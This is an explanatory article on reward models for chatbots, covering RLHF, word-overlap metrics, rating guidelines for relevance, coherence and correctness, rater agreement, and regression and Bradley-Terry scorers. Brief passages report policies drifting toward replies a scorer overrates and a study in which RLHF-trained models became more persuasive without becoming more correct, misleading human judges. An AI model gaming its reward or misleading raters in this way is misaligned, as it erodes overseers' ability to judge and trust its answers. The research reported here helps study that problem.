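# Reward models that score chatbot replies on relevance, coherence and correctness, and their training on validation data

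## What is a reward model, and where does it fit in training a chatbot?

A reward model, or scorer, is a machine-learning model that takes a conversation and a candidate reply and returns a number estimating how good the reply is. Developers train it on judgements that people (or other models) have made of earlier replies, then use its scores to train a chatbot or to choose among replies a chatbot has already written. Most scorers return a single overall number, but some return separate scores for qualities such as relevance (whether the reply addresses what the user asked), coherence (whether it makes sense as a whole and fits the conversation so far) and correctness (whether what it states is true).

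Reward models are best known for their use in reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare or rate a sample of replies, a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and developers then train the chatbot to write replies that score higher. When OpenAI announced ChatGPT in 2022, it said it had used RLHF to train it.

### Why a learned scorer

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The chatbot writes a reply, something scores it, and the training program adjusts the chatbot's parameters to make high-scoring replies more likely. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), this stage used 31,000 prompts for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose methods ChatGPT followed. If people scored ten replies to each prompt, they would have to make 310,000 judgements, and training would have to pause while they did. A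 second run with one setting changed would produce different replies, which would need new judgements.

A cheaper substitute is to compare each reply with a reference reply written by a person and count the words they share. BLEU, a measure devised for machine translation, counts shared sequences of one to four words and lowers the score of replies that are shorter than the reference. This is reasonable for translation, because good translations of a sentence tend to resemble each other, but two good replies to a remark may have nothing in common. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which someone suggests seeing a film. The reference reply declines in favour of something active, while the chatbot's reply accepts and mentions a new film about Turing. Both replies are acceptable, but the chatbot's gets a BLEU score of zero.

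They also compared such measures with human ratings. On Twitter conversations, the four-word version of BLEU had a rank correlation of 0.34 with people's ratings, where 1 means the same ordering and 0 means no relation. On technical conversations about the Ubuntu operating system, the correlation was 0.12, too small to distinguish from zero. When they randomly split the human judges into two groups, the groups' ratings correlated at about 0.95, so noise in the human ratings cannot explain the low correlations with BLEU.

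Overlap measures can also give a wrong reply a high score. Zhang and Traum (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue*, give the example of a reply that differs from its reference by one word, with "No" instead of "Yes" before "I love going to Disney World every year". The change reverses the answer, but the reply still scores 89 out of 100 on BLEU. Another reply, which is natural and means much the same as its reference, scores 3. In their experiment, two people and two language models rated replies in 20 dialogues. The human and model ratings agreed closely with each other but not with the overlap measures. The sample is small and one of the two people was an author, so the Disney World example is probably stronger evidence than the correlation.

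Overlap measures are still useful for comparing whole systems, where errors on single replies average out. In *CUS-QA* (2025), a study of question answering, BLEU and similar measures correlated above 0.85 with human judgements of correctness when comparing systems that answered text questions. They were less reliable on individual answers, and reinforcement learning needs a score for each answer.

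The case against word overlap is still weaker than it was in 2016. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) took 889 requests from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two chatbots' answers, and gave BLEU five machine-written reference answers for each. BLEU picked the answer the user had preferred 74.2% of the time, compared with 65.1% for always picking the longer answer and 77.6% for a scorer with 27 billion parameters (75.6% in the paper's introduction). They also trained chatbots with BLEU as the reward. A 7-billion-parameter model's average on four benchmarks rose from 34.3 to 44.6 with BLEU and to 45.9 with a learned scorer. But the result depends on the references. With a single reference from a weak model, agreement with users fell to 60.9%, worse than always picking the longer answer. BLEU also did poorly on mathematics, where equivalent expressions can look different.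 Word overlap can therefore be useful when a strong model has already written good answers to the same prompts. A learned scorer needs no reference answer, which matters most in open conversation.

### From text predictor to chatbot

A chatbot begins as a base model, a language model that has learned from a large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). In Lambert's example, a base model given a question about the capital of France may continue with more questions about capitals instead of answering. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, set out the three-stage recipe that turns a base model into an assistant.

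Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first. Developers collect prompts paired with good replies and train the model to reproduce the replies, still by predicting one token at a time. They usually exclude the prompt's tokens from the training objective so that the model learns to answer users rather than imitate them. Around the time of InstructGPT, about 10,000 examples were enough for this stage.

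In reinforcement learning terms, the fine-tuned model is a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in a given situation. For a chatbot, the situation is the conversation so far and the action is a whole reply.

Next the developers train the scorer. Labellers see several replies to the same prompt and mark which they prefer, and the scorer learns to predict their choices. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number. InstructGPT used 33,000 prompts for this step. Its labellers mostly compared replies from the fine-tuned policy, along with some from policies already in reinforcement learning. This is sensible because the scorer then learns from the kind of replies it will later judge.

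In the last stage, the policy generates replies to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm updates the policy's parameters, all without human involvement. InstructGPT used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) for this update. Unlike supervised fine-tuning, which gives the policy one reply to copy, reinforcement learning grades the policy's own replies, including the bad ones.

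The training objective fits on one line:

maximise over π:  E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a prompt, y is a reply, and r(x, y) is the scorer's rating of that reply to that prompt. The policy in training is π, and π₀ is the model it started from, normally the result of supervised fine-tuning. E is the average over prompts and over the replies that π generates for them. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far π has moved from π₀. It is the average, again over replies that π generates, of the logarithm of π's probability for the reply divided by π₀'s. It is zero when the two models give every reply the same probability, and it grows as π gives more probability to replies that π₀ would seldom have produced. The positive number β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from π₀.

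The best possible π multiplies each reply's original probability by exp(r(x, y)/β) and rescales the results so that they sum to one. If one reply scores a point higher than another, its odds against the other rise by a factor of about 7 when β is 0.5, and about 22,000 when β is 0.1. A small β therefore lets modest differences in score, including mistaken ones, almost entirely determine which replies π produces. The penalty is needed because the scorer only approximates human judgement, and without it a policy tends to drift towards replies that the scorer rates too highly.

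By 2026 this recipe was one part of a longer process. When a program can check an answer, as it can for many mathematical problems, developers use the result of the check as the reward, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Lambert describes how the last training stage of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, combined verifiable rewards with scorers for general preferences. A program can sometimes check correctness, but it mostly cannot check relevance and coherence in open conversation, so a learned scorer or a person still has to judge them.

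### Selecting replies and building data

A scorer can also improve a chatbot's answers without changing the chatbot. In best-of-n sampling, the chatbot writes n replies to the same prompt, the scorer rates each one, and the user sees only the reply with the highest score. Each answer therefore requires the computation to generate n replies and score them.

Developers can instead keep the best replies as training data, a procedure they call rejection sampling. The policy writes several replies to each prompt, commonly 10 to 30, the scorer rates them all, and supervised fine-tuning continues on the best ones. Developers can choose the best replies for each prompt or the best across all prompts. Lambert compares the two using five prompts with four replies each. Taking the best reply per prompt gives one example for every prompt, with scores from 0.6 to 0.9. Taking the five best overall gives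 two replies to the third prompt and none to the fifth, whose best reply scored only 0.6. Choosing the best overall relies on 0.7 on one prompt meaning the same as 0.7 on another, which training on comparisons between replies to the same prompt does not guarantee. Lambert also proposes fine-tuning a second copy of the policy on replies picked at random, as a control. If the copy trained on the scorer's choices does no better, the scorer is adding nothing on those prompts.

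The same scores can produce preference pairs. If four replies to a prompt score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, a developer can record the first as preferred to the last. Developers can then use such pairs to train another scorer, or to train the chatbot directly with a method such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no scorer during training.

### Training, validation and test sets

A model can do well on the examples it learned from just by memorising them, so developers divide their data before training. They fit the model's parameters to the training set only. They use the validation set, or development set, to compare versions of the model and decide, for example, how many layers to use, how fast to train and when to stop. They keep the test set aside until the end, then use it to estimate performance on new data. They need this separate set because if a team tries fifty versions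 and keeps the one with the best validation result, part of that version's lead is luck, so its validation result overstates how good it is.

In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot*, for example, Serban, Sankar and colleagues (2017) paid crowd workers for 199,678 ratings of replies and divided them into 137,549 for training, 23,298 for validation and 38,831 for testing. They fitted a scoring model to the training ratings, used the validation ratings to choose its layer sizes and regularisation (a penalty on large parameters), and reported its accuracy on the test ratings.

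A chatbot project usually trains at least two models, the chatbot itself (the policy) and the reward model that scores its replies, and each has its own split between training and validation data. A prompt that developers held out from the chatbot's supervised fine-tuning may be a training example for the reward model, so the term "validation data" is ambiguous unless the reader knows which model it refers to.

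### MILABOT and Sparrow

Learning a reward from people predates today's chatbots. Lambert's history gives a central place to 2017 work by Christiano and colleagues, in which people compared clips of a program playing Atari games. Two dialogue systems built before ChatGPT show some of the basic choices involved.

The scoring model of Serban and colleagues was part of MILABOT, an entry in the Alexa Prize, Amazon's competition for university teams building conversational systems. MILABOT had 22 components that could each propose a reply, and a policy that picked one. The team did not know whether crowd workers' ratings matched what Alexa users wanted, so they built another model, which they called a "reward model", to predict the score from 1 to 5 that a user gave at the end of a conversation. It averaged several linear regressions on 23 features, including the length of the reply, the sentiment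 of the user's last message and the number of turns so far. The team had 4,340 scored dialogues, used 3,255 for training and 1,085 for testing, and set aside portions of the training dialogues to choose the regularisation.

The model trained on whole-conversation scores did only slightly better than always guessing the average score, with a mean squared error on the test dialogues of 0.96 against 0.99. Its rank correlation with users' scores was 0.19. The team blamed the small dataset and the many things besides the replies that affect a user's score, such as speech recognition errors. The labels were also coarse, because every reply carried the score of its whole conversation. A good answer early on counted as a bad one if a misunderstanding at the end annoyed the user. The model trained on ratings of single replies reached a rank correlation of 0.38, but with crowd workers' ratings rather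 than users' scores.

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that is much closer to current practice. Its scorers were language models with 70 billion parameters that read the conversation itself. One kind predicted which reply people would prefer, and another estimated the probability that Sparrow had broken a given rule, such as the one against offering financial advice. To make the preference scorer penalise irrelevant answers, the team added a random reply from elsewhere in their data, usually off topic, to every comparison.

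Sparrow used its scorers for reinforcement learning and for best-of-n selection among eight replies. During reinforcement learning, a KL penalty kept the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring reply. Four of the eight replies used for selection drew on web searches and four did not, so choosing a reply also determined whether to show evidence. Validation data played a small part in selection, because the formula compared each reply's preference score with the average on the validation set. Glaese and colleagues point out that selection adds computation to every user query, while reinforcement learning does so only during training. The two methods can be combined freely, and doing so gave their best results.

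The separate rule scorer was necessary. When the team trained the policy on the preference score alone, people liked its replies much better than the original model's, but it broke the rules more often. Adding the rule score to the reward reduced violations, and so did adding adversarial conversations to the training prompts. With both changes, the policy broke the rules least often, and people still preferred its replies to the original model's.

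## What do relevance, coherence and correctness mean, and do raters agree on them?

A reward model learns to reproduce its raters' labels, so the meaning of its scores depends on the instructions those raters followed. The instructions have to define relevance, coherence and correctness more precisely than everyday usage does, so that raters know how to score a reply that is true but irrelevant, or one that repeats itself. The rules for such cases differ between published datasets, and two of the best documented, HelpSteer2 and QA-Feedback, do not label exactly these three criteria.

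### The HelpSteer2 scales

HelpSteer2 is a public dataset of 21,362 rated replies that the chip company NVIDIA released in 2024 for training reward models. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, print the full guidelines. Raters scored each reply from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. In condensed form, the scales for correctness and coherence are:

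| Score | Correctness/completeness | Coherence/clarity |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Completely correct, with no necessary detail missing and nothing false or misleading | Perfectly clear and self-consistent throughout |
| 3 | Mostly correct, with a little information missing but nothing misleading | Mostly clear, with one or two confusing places |
| 2 | A mix of correct and incorrect information | A little unclear, with some inconsistencies or passages that are hard to follow |
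| 1 | Some correct elements, but mostly wrong or incomplete | Mostly hard to follow, with some clear parts |
| 0 | Completely wrong, or completely irrelevant to the prompt | Incomprehensible |

HelpSteer2's correctness scale covers completeness and relevance as well as accuracy. A true reply that leaves a little out scores 3, while a reply with false information scores 2 at most. HelpSteer2 has no relevance scale, so irrelevance also lowers the correctness score. Under correctness, raters can tick boxes for incorrect information, irrelevant information, missing key information and failure to address a false premise in the prompt.

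The coherence scale measures how clear and consistent a reply is, and it includes boxes for repetition, changes of style and contradictions. A reply can score much higher for coherence than for correctness. In one example from the guidelines, the prompt asks for a list of ways to prevent and treat eczema, and the reply tells the user that their body and soul may be tainted and that they need spiritual guidance. It gets 3 for coherence and 0 for correctness.

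About 29% of the prompts are conversations with several turns. Raters score only the last reply, but in the context of the whole conversation. The team still had to clarify whether coherence should include consistency with earlier turns. The written definition covers consistency within the reply, but a reply can be consistent with itself and still contradict an earlier one.

### The QA-Feedback error categories

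Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, asked raters to find errors instead of giving scores. Their dataset, QA-Feedback, consists of long answers to factual questions. Raters saw each answer alongside passages from Wikipedia and a reference answer written by a person. They marked the words at fault and named the type of error. The dataset has three categories:

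- irrelevance, repetition or incoherence, which applies to part of a sentence
- incorrect or unverifiable facts, which applies to a sentence
- incomplete information, which applies to the whole answer.

Text is irrelevant if it is neither an answer to the question nor "crucial auxiliary information" that helps the reader understand the answer. It is repetitive if it repeats earlier information, and incoherent if it has a major grammatical error, makes no sense, contradicts common sense or does not fit its context. A claim is incorrect if it conflicts with the passages, and unverifiable if no passage mentions it and it is not common knowledge. A reply is incomplete if it omits an answer found in the passages, or crucial background that appears in both the passages and the reference.

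Raters chose among five labels for faulty text. The team then merged the labels according to whether a rater needed the passages to detect the error, which put relevance and coherence in the same category. Only about 1% of the errors were cases of incoherence, so a score based on this category mostly measures irrelevance and repetition.

"Correct" also has a narrow meaning in QA-Feedback. A true statement counts as an error if the passages do not support it, unless it is common knowledge. A false statement that is also irrelevant counts only as irrelevant, because raters gave each piece of text one label and irrelevance took precedence. Factual errors made up 24% of the marked errors, a figure that therefore understates how many false statements the answers contained.

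### One question and four replies

Suppose a user asks which planet is the largest, and the chatbot answers Jupiter. The user then asks how long it takes to go round the Sun. The table shows four possible replies and how each scheme would probably treat them, assuming the QA-Feedback rater has a passage giving Jupiter's orbital period.

| Reply | Criterion it fails | HelpSteer2 | QA-Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
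| "Jupiter takes about 12 years to orbit the Sun." | None | 4 for correctness and coherence | No error |
| "Jupiter has four large moons, which Galileo observed in 1610." | Relevance | 0 for correctness | Irrelevant, with the answer missing |
| "About 12 years Jupiter takes, the orbit, about 12 years, it takes about 12 years." | Coherence | Low coherence | Repetitive or incoherent |
| "Jupiter takes about 30 years to orbit the Sun." | Correctness | 0 or 1 for correctness | Incorrect fact |

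On HelpSteer2's 0–4 correctness scale, the true reply about moons scores no higher than the one with the false orbital period, so users can't tell from a scorer trained only on that scale which fault a reply has. QA-Feedback puts the reply about moons and the garbled reply in the same category, although the first is clear and the second answers the question.

The garbled reply is repetitive rather than contradictory because a contradiction would also make it fail on correctness. If a reply gives the orbital period as 12 years and then as 30, at least one of the figures is wrong. Some overlap between the criteria is unavoidable under any guidelines.

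Relevance is also hard to judge in borderline cases. Suppose the reply gives the right period and adds that Jupiter is about five times as far from the Sun as Earth is. The user did not ask for this, but it helps explain why the orbit takes so long. Under the QA-Feedback rules, the label depends on whether the person who wrote the reference answer happened to include this background. If they did, and the passages also contain it, leaving it out of the reply is an error, but if they did not, including it is an error.

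HelpSteer2 leaves more to the rater, who can record the extra detail under verbosity without lowering the correctness score. In one of its examples, the prompt asks for a yes or no. A reply of "No" gets 4 for helpfulness and a full sentence with the same meaning gets 3, but both get 4 for correctness. For a chatbot that answers general questions, a sensible rule might be to accept background that helps the user understand or use the answer, and to mark down other extra detail. The guidelines should include an example of whichever rule is chosen, because otherwise each rater will invent their own rule.

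### Labels in dialogue evaluation

Researchers who evaluate whole conversations use different labels. *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (Mendonça, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 round of the Dialog System Technology Challenge (DSTC), a recurring research competition. Entrants had to predict people's ratings of conversations on ten dimensions: empathy, trust, skill, talent, capability, relevance, non-repetition, proactivity, curiosity and overall quality. Relevance has its usual meaning, that replies address the context or question with pertinent information. Non-repetition is rated separately, whereas HelpSteer2 places repetition under coherence and QA-Feedback groups it with irrelevance.

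No dimension covers coherence or correctness. The closest to correctness are ratings of whether the chatbot seems trustworthy, skilled or capable, which record an impression. The organisers' baseline, a language model instructed to score the conversations, used different definitions for some dimensions. Its instructions tied both skill and talent to "providing accurate and relevant information", which the human raters' definitions did not mention. Its skill scores had a rank correlation of −0.10 with people's. The different definitions may be part of the reason, but the baseline did poorly in general. Its average correlation over the ten dimensions was 0.17, which was still the best result in the competition.

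Combining datasets made the labels less consistent in *Neural Models and Language Model Prompting for the Multidimensional Evaluation* (Elizabeth, Kasicka and colleagues, 2025). The team had only 185 rated conversations from the DSTC organisers, so they added two older datasets with different labels. They averaged the older "informative" and "coherence" ratings and treated the result as relevance, and they converted "consistent" into trust. The relevance scale also ran from 0 to 100 in the training data but from 1 to 10 in the test data. Each DSTC conversation had only one rater, so nobody can calculate how well raters agreed on any of the ten dimensions.

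The closest match to the three criteria is in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), where raters answered separate yes-or-no questions about whether each reply went off topic, whether it was factually incorrect "regardless of what the request said", and whether it contradicted itself. Other questions covered repetition and whether the reply misrepresented information in the request. Under this scheme, the reply about Jupiter's moons has only an error of relevance.

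### How far raters agree

Wang and colleagues measured agreement on HelpSteer2 with quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises a disagreement by the square of its size:

κ = 1 − (mean squared difference between two raters of the same reply) / (mean squared difference expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means raters always gave the same score, and 0 means they agreed no more than they would by chance. In the final dataset, kappa was 0.793 for correctness and 0.428 for coherence. Both figures describe the ratings that remained after the team had clarified the guidelines and filtered out many ratings, partly because raters disagreed. A new group of raters would probably agree less.

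Much of the low kappa for coherence comes from a lack of variation in the scores, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that raters do not know what the word means. Coherence scores average 3.64 out of 4, with a standard deviation of 0.65, while correctness scores average 2.96, with a standard deviation of 1.27. If two raters use the scale in the same way, the mean squared difference expected by chance is twice the square of the standard deviation. Two correctness scores picked at random would then typically differ by about 1.8 points, and a kappa of 0.793 implies that two raters of the same reply differed by about 0.8. For coherence, the corresponding figures are 0.9 and 0.7. This calculation is rough, because the published standard deviations may describe averages over several raters, but it suggests that raters were no further apart on coherence than on correctness.

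Better chatbots are the likely cause. In the original HelpSteer dataset, built with replies from a single older model, coherence averaged 3.30 (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023, *HELPSTEER*). The replies in HelpSteer2 came mostly from stronger models, and most were already clear and consistent. Coherence scores therefore do little to distinguish these replies, and much of the remaining variation is disagreement between raters. Coherence could still matter during reinforcement learning if the policy began to produce broken text, but a scorer trained on this data would have seen few examples of such text.

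For QA-Feedback, Wu and colleagues had two people check the same 300 answers. They agreed on whether a sub-sentence was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent 83% of the time, on whether a sentence contained a factual error 92% of the time, and on whether an answer was missing information 85% of the time. These percentages aren't corrected for chance agreement, which can be high. For example, raters called 75% of answers incomplete. Two people who did so at random would agree 62.5% of the time, so 85% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6. Raters rarely agreed on exactly which words were at fault, so the team settled for labels on sentences and parts of sentences.

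### Why correctness is so close to helpfulness

In HelpSteer2, helpfulness has a correlation of 0.943 with correctness and 0.498 with coherence. Squaring these correlations shows that correctness by itself accounts for 89% of the variation in helpfulness, and coherence by itself for 25%.

The original HelpSteer showed the same pattern, with correlations of 0.853 and 0.635. Wang and colleagues found that correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity together accounted for 73.0% of the variation in helpfulness. Correctness alone accounts for 72.7%, so the other three added almost nothing. The labels can still serve as separate tests. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used them to examine how well reward models capture each quality.

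In the HelpSteer2 paper, Wang and colleagues suggest that once almost every reply is coherent, factual accuracy decides which replies are helpful. This is plausible, but the definitions also make correctness and helpfulness scores rise together. A reply gets 4 for correctness only if it is accurate, leaves out nothing necessary and fully carries out the task, so such a reply is likely to be helpful.

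Another reason is that the same people scored both qualities, so a general impression of a reply could influence both scores. Hosking and colleagues found evidence of this when they showed raters some prompts with replies that the same model had written to different prompts. Such a reply should fail on relevance, but it is no more likely than any other to contain false statements or contradict itself. Raters correctly marked these replies down for relevance, but they also reported more factual errors and contradictions in them, even though the instructions told them to judge each criterion separately.

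They also collected overall ratings from people who had not checked for errors, and tested how well the error labels predicted those ratings. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating most, while factual errors had a much smaller effect. When the people who checked for errors also gave overall ratings, almost every type of error correlated more strongly with the rating. The tasks were summaries, product descriptions and how-to questions, so the results may not apply directly to HelpSteer2's prompts. Still, the correlation of 0.943 is weak evidence that people reward factual accuracy for its own sake. A developer who uses HelpSteer2's helpfulness and correctness scores as two separate rewards is largely counting the same judgement twice.

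### What raters miss when they judge correctness

Raters can agree with each other and still be wrong, and they often lack the knowledge or time to check whether a reply is correct. HelpSteer2's raters could mark themselves unsure when they couldn't verify key information. The team removed prompts containing code because its raters lacked the expertise to judge them, so the dataset is almost no help in judging whether a program is correct. For questions that need internet access, a reply that declines to answer ranks above one with made-up facts under the guidelines.

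Agreement about facts seems to depend on whether raters have the evidence in front of them. In QA-Feedback, where raters were given the passages, they agreed more often about factual errors than about anything else. Hosking and colleagues told their raters to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, and those raters agreed least about factual errors. Their agreement on Gwet's AC1, another measure that corrects for chance, was 0.64 for factual errors and 0.94 for refusals. The two studies used different measures and tasks, but the reversal makes sense because checking a fact takes work, whereas anyone can see that a chatbot has refused.

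Tone can influence people when they do not check the replies. Hosking and colleagues tested this by giving models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously and uncertainly or authoritatively and persuasively. Crowd workers looked for errors in the replies, and the researchers carefully checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error. The table shows the percentage of replies in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

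| Tone of the replies | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The assertive replies contained the most errors, but the crowd workers found the fewest in them. By the researchers' count, the error rate for assertive replies was about twice that for cautious ones, while the crowd workers put it at less than a third. Cautious replies tended to be shorter and made fewer claims, which explains part of the real difference. The researchers concede that their own labels are not strictly unbiased, but this seems unlikely to account for a gap this large. Tone had no significant effect on judgements of relevance or contradiction, although raters overlooked repetition in assertive replies. The raters' bias towards assertive replies is therefore mostly a problem for correctness.

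*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) later found a smaller effect in a different setting. In the study, 800 people each read one explanation of a model's reasoning about whether the behaviour in an image and text was morally acceptable, then said whether it contained an error. They reported an error in 50.4% of hedged explanations, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones. After allowing for the type of error, a confident tone reduced the odds of reporting an error by about 39% compared with a neutral tone. It made almost no difference to how much people said they trusted the system. Moral judgements have no agreed answer to look up, so the size of the effect may differ for ordinary factual questions.

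Park and colleagues also planted particular kinds of error. People noticed 69.0% of contradictions and 66.3% of invented details but only 39.4% of omissions, and they reported an error in 15.5% of the explanations that had none. The low rate for omissions matters for any correctness label that includes completeness, as HelpSteer2's does, because raters have to notice what is missing. Raters for QA-Feedback have an easier task because they are given passages and a reference answer to compare with the reply.

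People's preference for confidence may really be a dislike of hedging. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examined the preference data used to train reward models and found that people chose plain statements slightly more often than emphatic ones, so there was no sign that they wanted extra certainty. They did avoid expressions of doubt. Similarly, Hosking and colleagues' raters gave cautious replies the lowest overall scores and assertive replies only slightly higher scores than ordinary ones. A chatbot that says "probably" when it has good reason to be unsure is therefore likely to get a lower score.

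Training on human feedback can make raters' task harder still. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), people judged whether a model's answers from before and after such training were correct. Their error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5% on question answering and from 31.3% to 45.7% on programming. They approved of more answers after training, although the answers were barely more correct. People may therefore judge the next model less well than their labels for an earlier, less persuasive one suggest.

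Scorers trained on such labels also learn to penalise hedging. The review *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) describes a bias towards high-certainty replies in a reward model and in a chatbot trained with direct preference optimisation. *One Bias After Another* (2026) says an unbiased scorer should rank a plain correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, then a hedged wrong one, and a plain wrong answer last. All the reward models tested in the paper scored plain wrong answers above hedged wrong ones, and their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer expressed uncertainty.

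## How is a scorer built and trained?

The kind of label people give largely determines which scorer a developer can train. Ratings like HelpSteer2's suit a regression model, which learns to predict the rating. Choices between two replies suit a Bradley–Terry model, which learns to score the preferred reply higher. Marked errors like those in QA-Feedback suit classifiers that check a reply piece by piece. Developers can also use either ratings or choices to train a language model as a judge that writes its verdict in words.

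| Design | What it reads | What it returns | What it learns from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | A conversation and one reply | One number per criterion, on the raters' scale | Squared distance from the ratings |
| Bradley–Terry | A conversation and one reply | One number with no fixed scale | Probability of the raters' choices |
| Span classifiers | A question and a reply cut into pieces, with source passages for some criteria | "Error" or "no error" for each piece | Classification mistakes on each piece |
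| Generative judge | A conversation and usually two replies | A written verdict, with or without reasoning | Example verdicts, or a reward for correct ones |

Except for generative judges, these scorers are built in much the same way. For each token it reads, a language model computes a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, which it normally uses to predict the next token. To build a scorer, developers replace the prediction layer with a small new layer that turns a hidden state into a score. In a typical chatbot model, a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it. Only the hidden state of the reply's last token can therefore reflect the whole reply, so scorers usually compute the score from it.

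### Regression

A regression scorer computes one weighted sum of the hidden state for each criterion:

score_k = w_k · h(x, y) + b_k

Here h(x, y) is the hidden state after prompt x and reply y, and w_k and b_k are the weights and constant for criterion k. Training minimises the average of (score_k − rating_k)² over all replies and criteria. If raters gave a reply a 1 for correctness, a prediction of 1.5 adds 0.25 to the total and a prediction of 3 adds 4, so one large miss adds more than several small ones.

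For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues started from the base version of Llama 3 70B, Meta's 70-billion-parameter language model. They added a linear layer with five outputs, one for each criterion the raters scored. They used 95% of the data for training and 5% for validation, and trained for two epochs, or passes through the training set, with 128 examples per update. They tried five learning rates and kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. If each rated reply counts as one example, the run took about 320 updates. The base model could already process and compare text, so training only had to teach it the raters' scale.

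This loss weights the five criteria equally, but those whose ratings vary more have more influence on it. Going by the published standard deviations, a scorer that always guessed the average rating would have a squared error of about 1.6 on correctness and 0.4 on coherence. Helpfulness and correctness together make up about two-thirds of the error that training can remove, and coherence about 9%. A scorer can therefore have a low overall loss and still judge coherence poorly, so a developer who needs the coherence score should check its validation error separately.

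Predicting the average rating of similar replies minimises squared error, so a middling correctness score can mean either that a reply is half correct or that it may be entirely right or entirely wrong. Suppose a reply gives a date that the scorer cannot check, and half of such replies in the training data were rated 4 and the other half 0. The best prediction is 2, which is also the right score for a reply known to mix true and false statements.

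The main advantage of regression is that its scores keep the meaning of the rating scale. A 4 for correctness should mean the same on any prompt, so developers can set a threshold and discard every reply below it. Wang and colleagues also argue that a separate verbosity output helps the scorer separate length from quality. This is plausible, but the five outputs share one hidden state, and nothing in the loss prevents the correctness output from depending on length.

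NVIDIA published a larger scorer of the same design, Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, which rates every chatbot turn in a conversation. Its scores are typically between 0 and 4, but they can fall outside that range because they come from a linear layer, which doesn't limit its output. Its input is limited to 4,096 tokens, so a long conversation may not fit. Developers who want a single reward still have to weight the scores.

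### Bradley–Terry

A choice between two replies does not record how good either one is, so there is no rating to predict. The Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians devised in the 1950s for paired comparisons, assumes that each reply has a strength and wins in proportion to it. Writing the strengths as exponentials of the scores r_A and r_B keeps them positive:

P(A beats B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))

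Dividing the top and bottom by e^(r_A) gives

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B)

The sigmoid function turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Training looks for the scores that make the raters' choices most probable. If the choices are independent, their joint probability is a product with one factor per pair, and taking the negative logarithm turns it into a sum. Each pair then contributes

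loss = −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Suppose a user asks how long Jupiter takes to orbit the Sun. The scorer gives 1.2 to a reply with the right period and 0.4 to a reply about Jupiter's moons. The difference is 0.8, which corresponds to a probability of 0.69 that a rater prefers the first reply. If the rater does prefer it, the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37. If the rater prefers the reply about moons, which has a probability of 0.31, the loss is 1.17. Training adjusts the score difference in proportion to one minus the probability of the rater's choice, so the less likely choice has more than twice the effect of the more likely one.

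The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding any function of the prompt, f(x), to every score therefore leaves it unchanged:

[r(x, A) + f(x)] − [r(x, B) + f(x)] = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

If the offset f(x) is 5 for the Jupiter question, the scores become 6.2 and 5.4 and the loss is still 0.37. Another prompt could have a different offset. As Wang and colleagues point out, a reply that scores 4 on one prompt is not necessarily better than a reply that scores 2 on another.

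The offset does no harm in best-of-n sampling, where all the candidates answer the same prompt. It also leaves the ideal policy under the KL-penalised objective unchanged, because it multiplies the weight of every reply to a prompt by the same factor, and rescaling removes that factor. But it does rule out a fixed quality threshold. Wang and colleagues argue that it also makes chatbot training harder, which can be true in practice even though the ideal policy is the same. PPO, for example, estimates how much reward to expect from each prompt, and until that estimate is accurate, an ordinary reply to a prompt with a high offset can look like a good one.

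Comparing replies to different prompts is one possible remedy. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) tested this on the HelpSteer and UltraFeedback datasets, and it produced better scorers than comparing replies to the same prompt. The gain was large when the two replies to each prompt were very similar. Ordinary classifiers also generally did better than Bradley–Terry models. However, the labels came from an existing reward model rather than from people, who may find it harder than a model does to compare answers to unrelated questions.

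A Bradley–Terry score also cannot show why a reply won. The reply about Jupiter's moons and a reply with the wrong orbital period might lose to the correct one by the same margin. A developer who wants separate scores for relevance, coherence and correctness has to ask raters to choose the better reply on each.

### Comparing and combining the two losses

Comparisons of regression with Bradley–Terry used to be unreliable because the two methods need different kinds of label, and the available datasets also differed in their prompts and replies. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) removed this problem by publishing preferences for the same pairs of replies that HelpSteer2's raters had scored. Raters marked one reply as slightly better, better or much better than the other. They could not declare a tie, but they could reject both replies as invalid. After dropping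 pairs on which raters disagreed widely or had no clear overall preference, the team had 6,766 pairs for training and 352 for validation.

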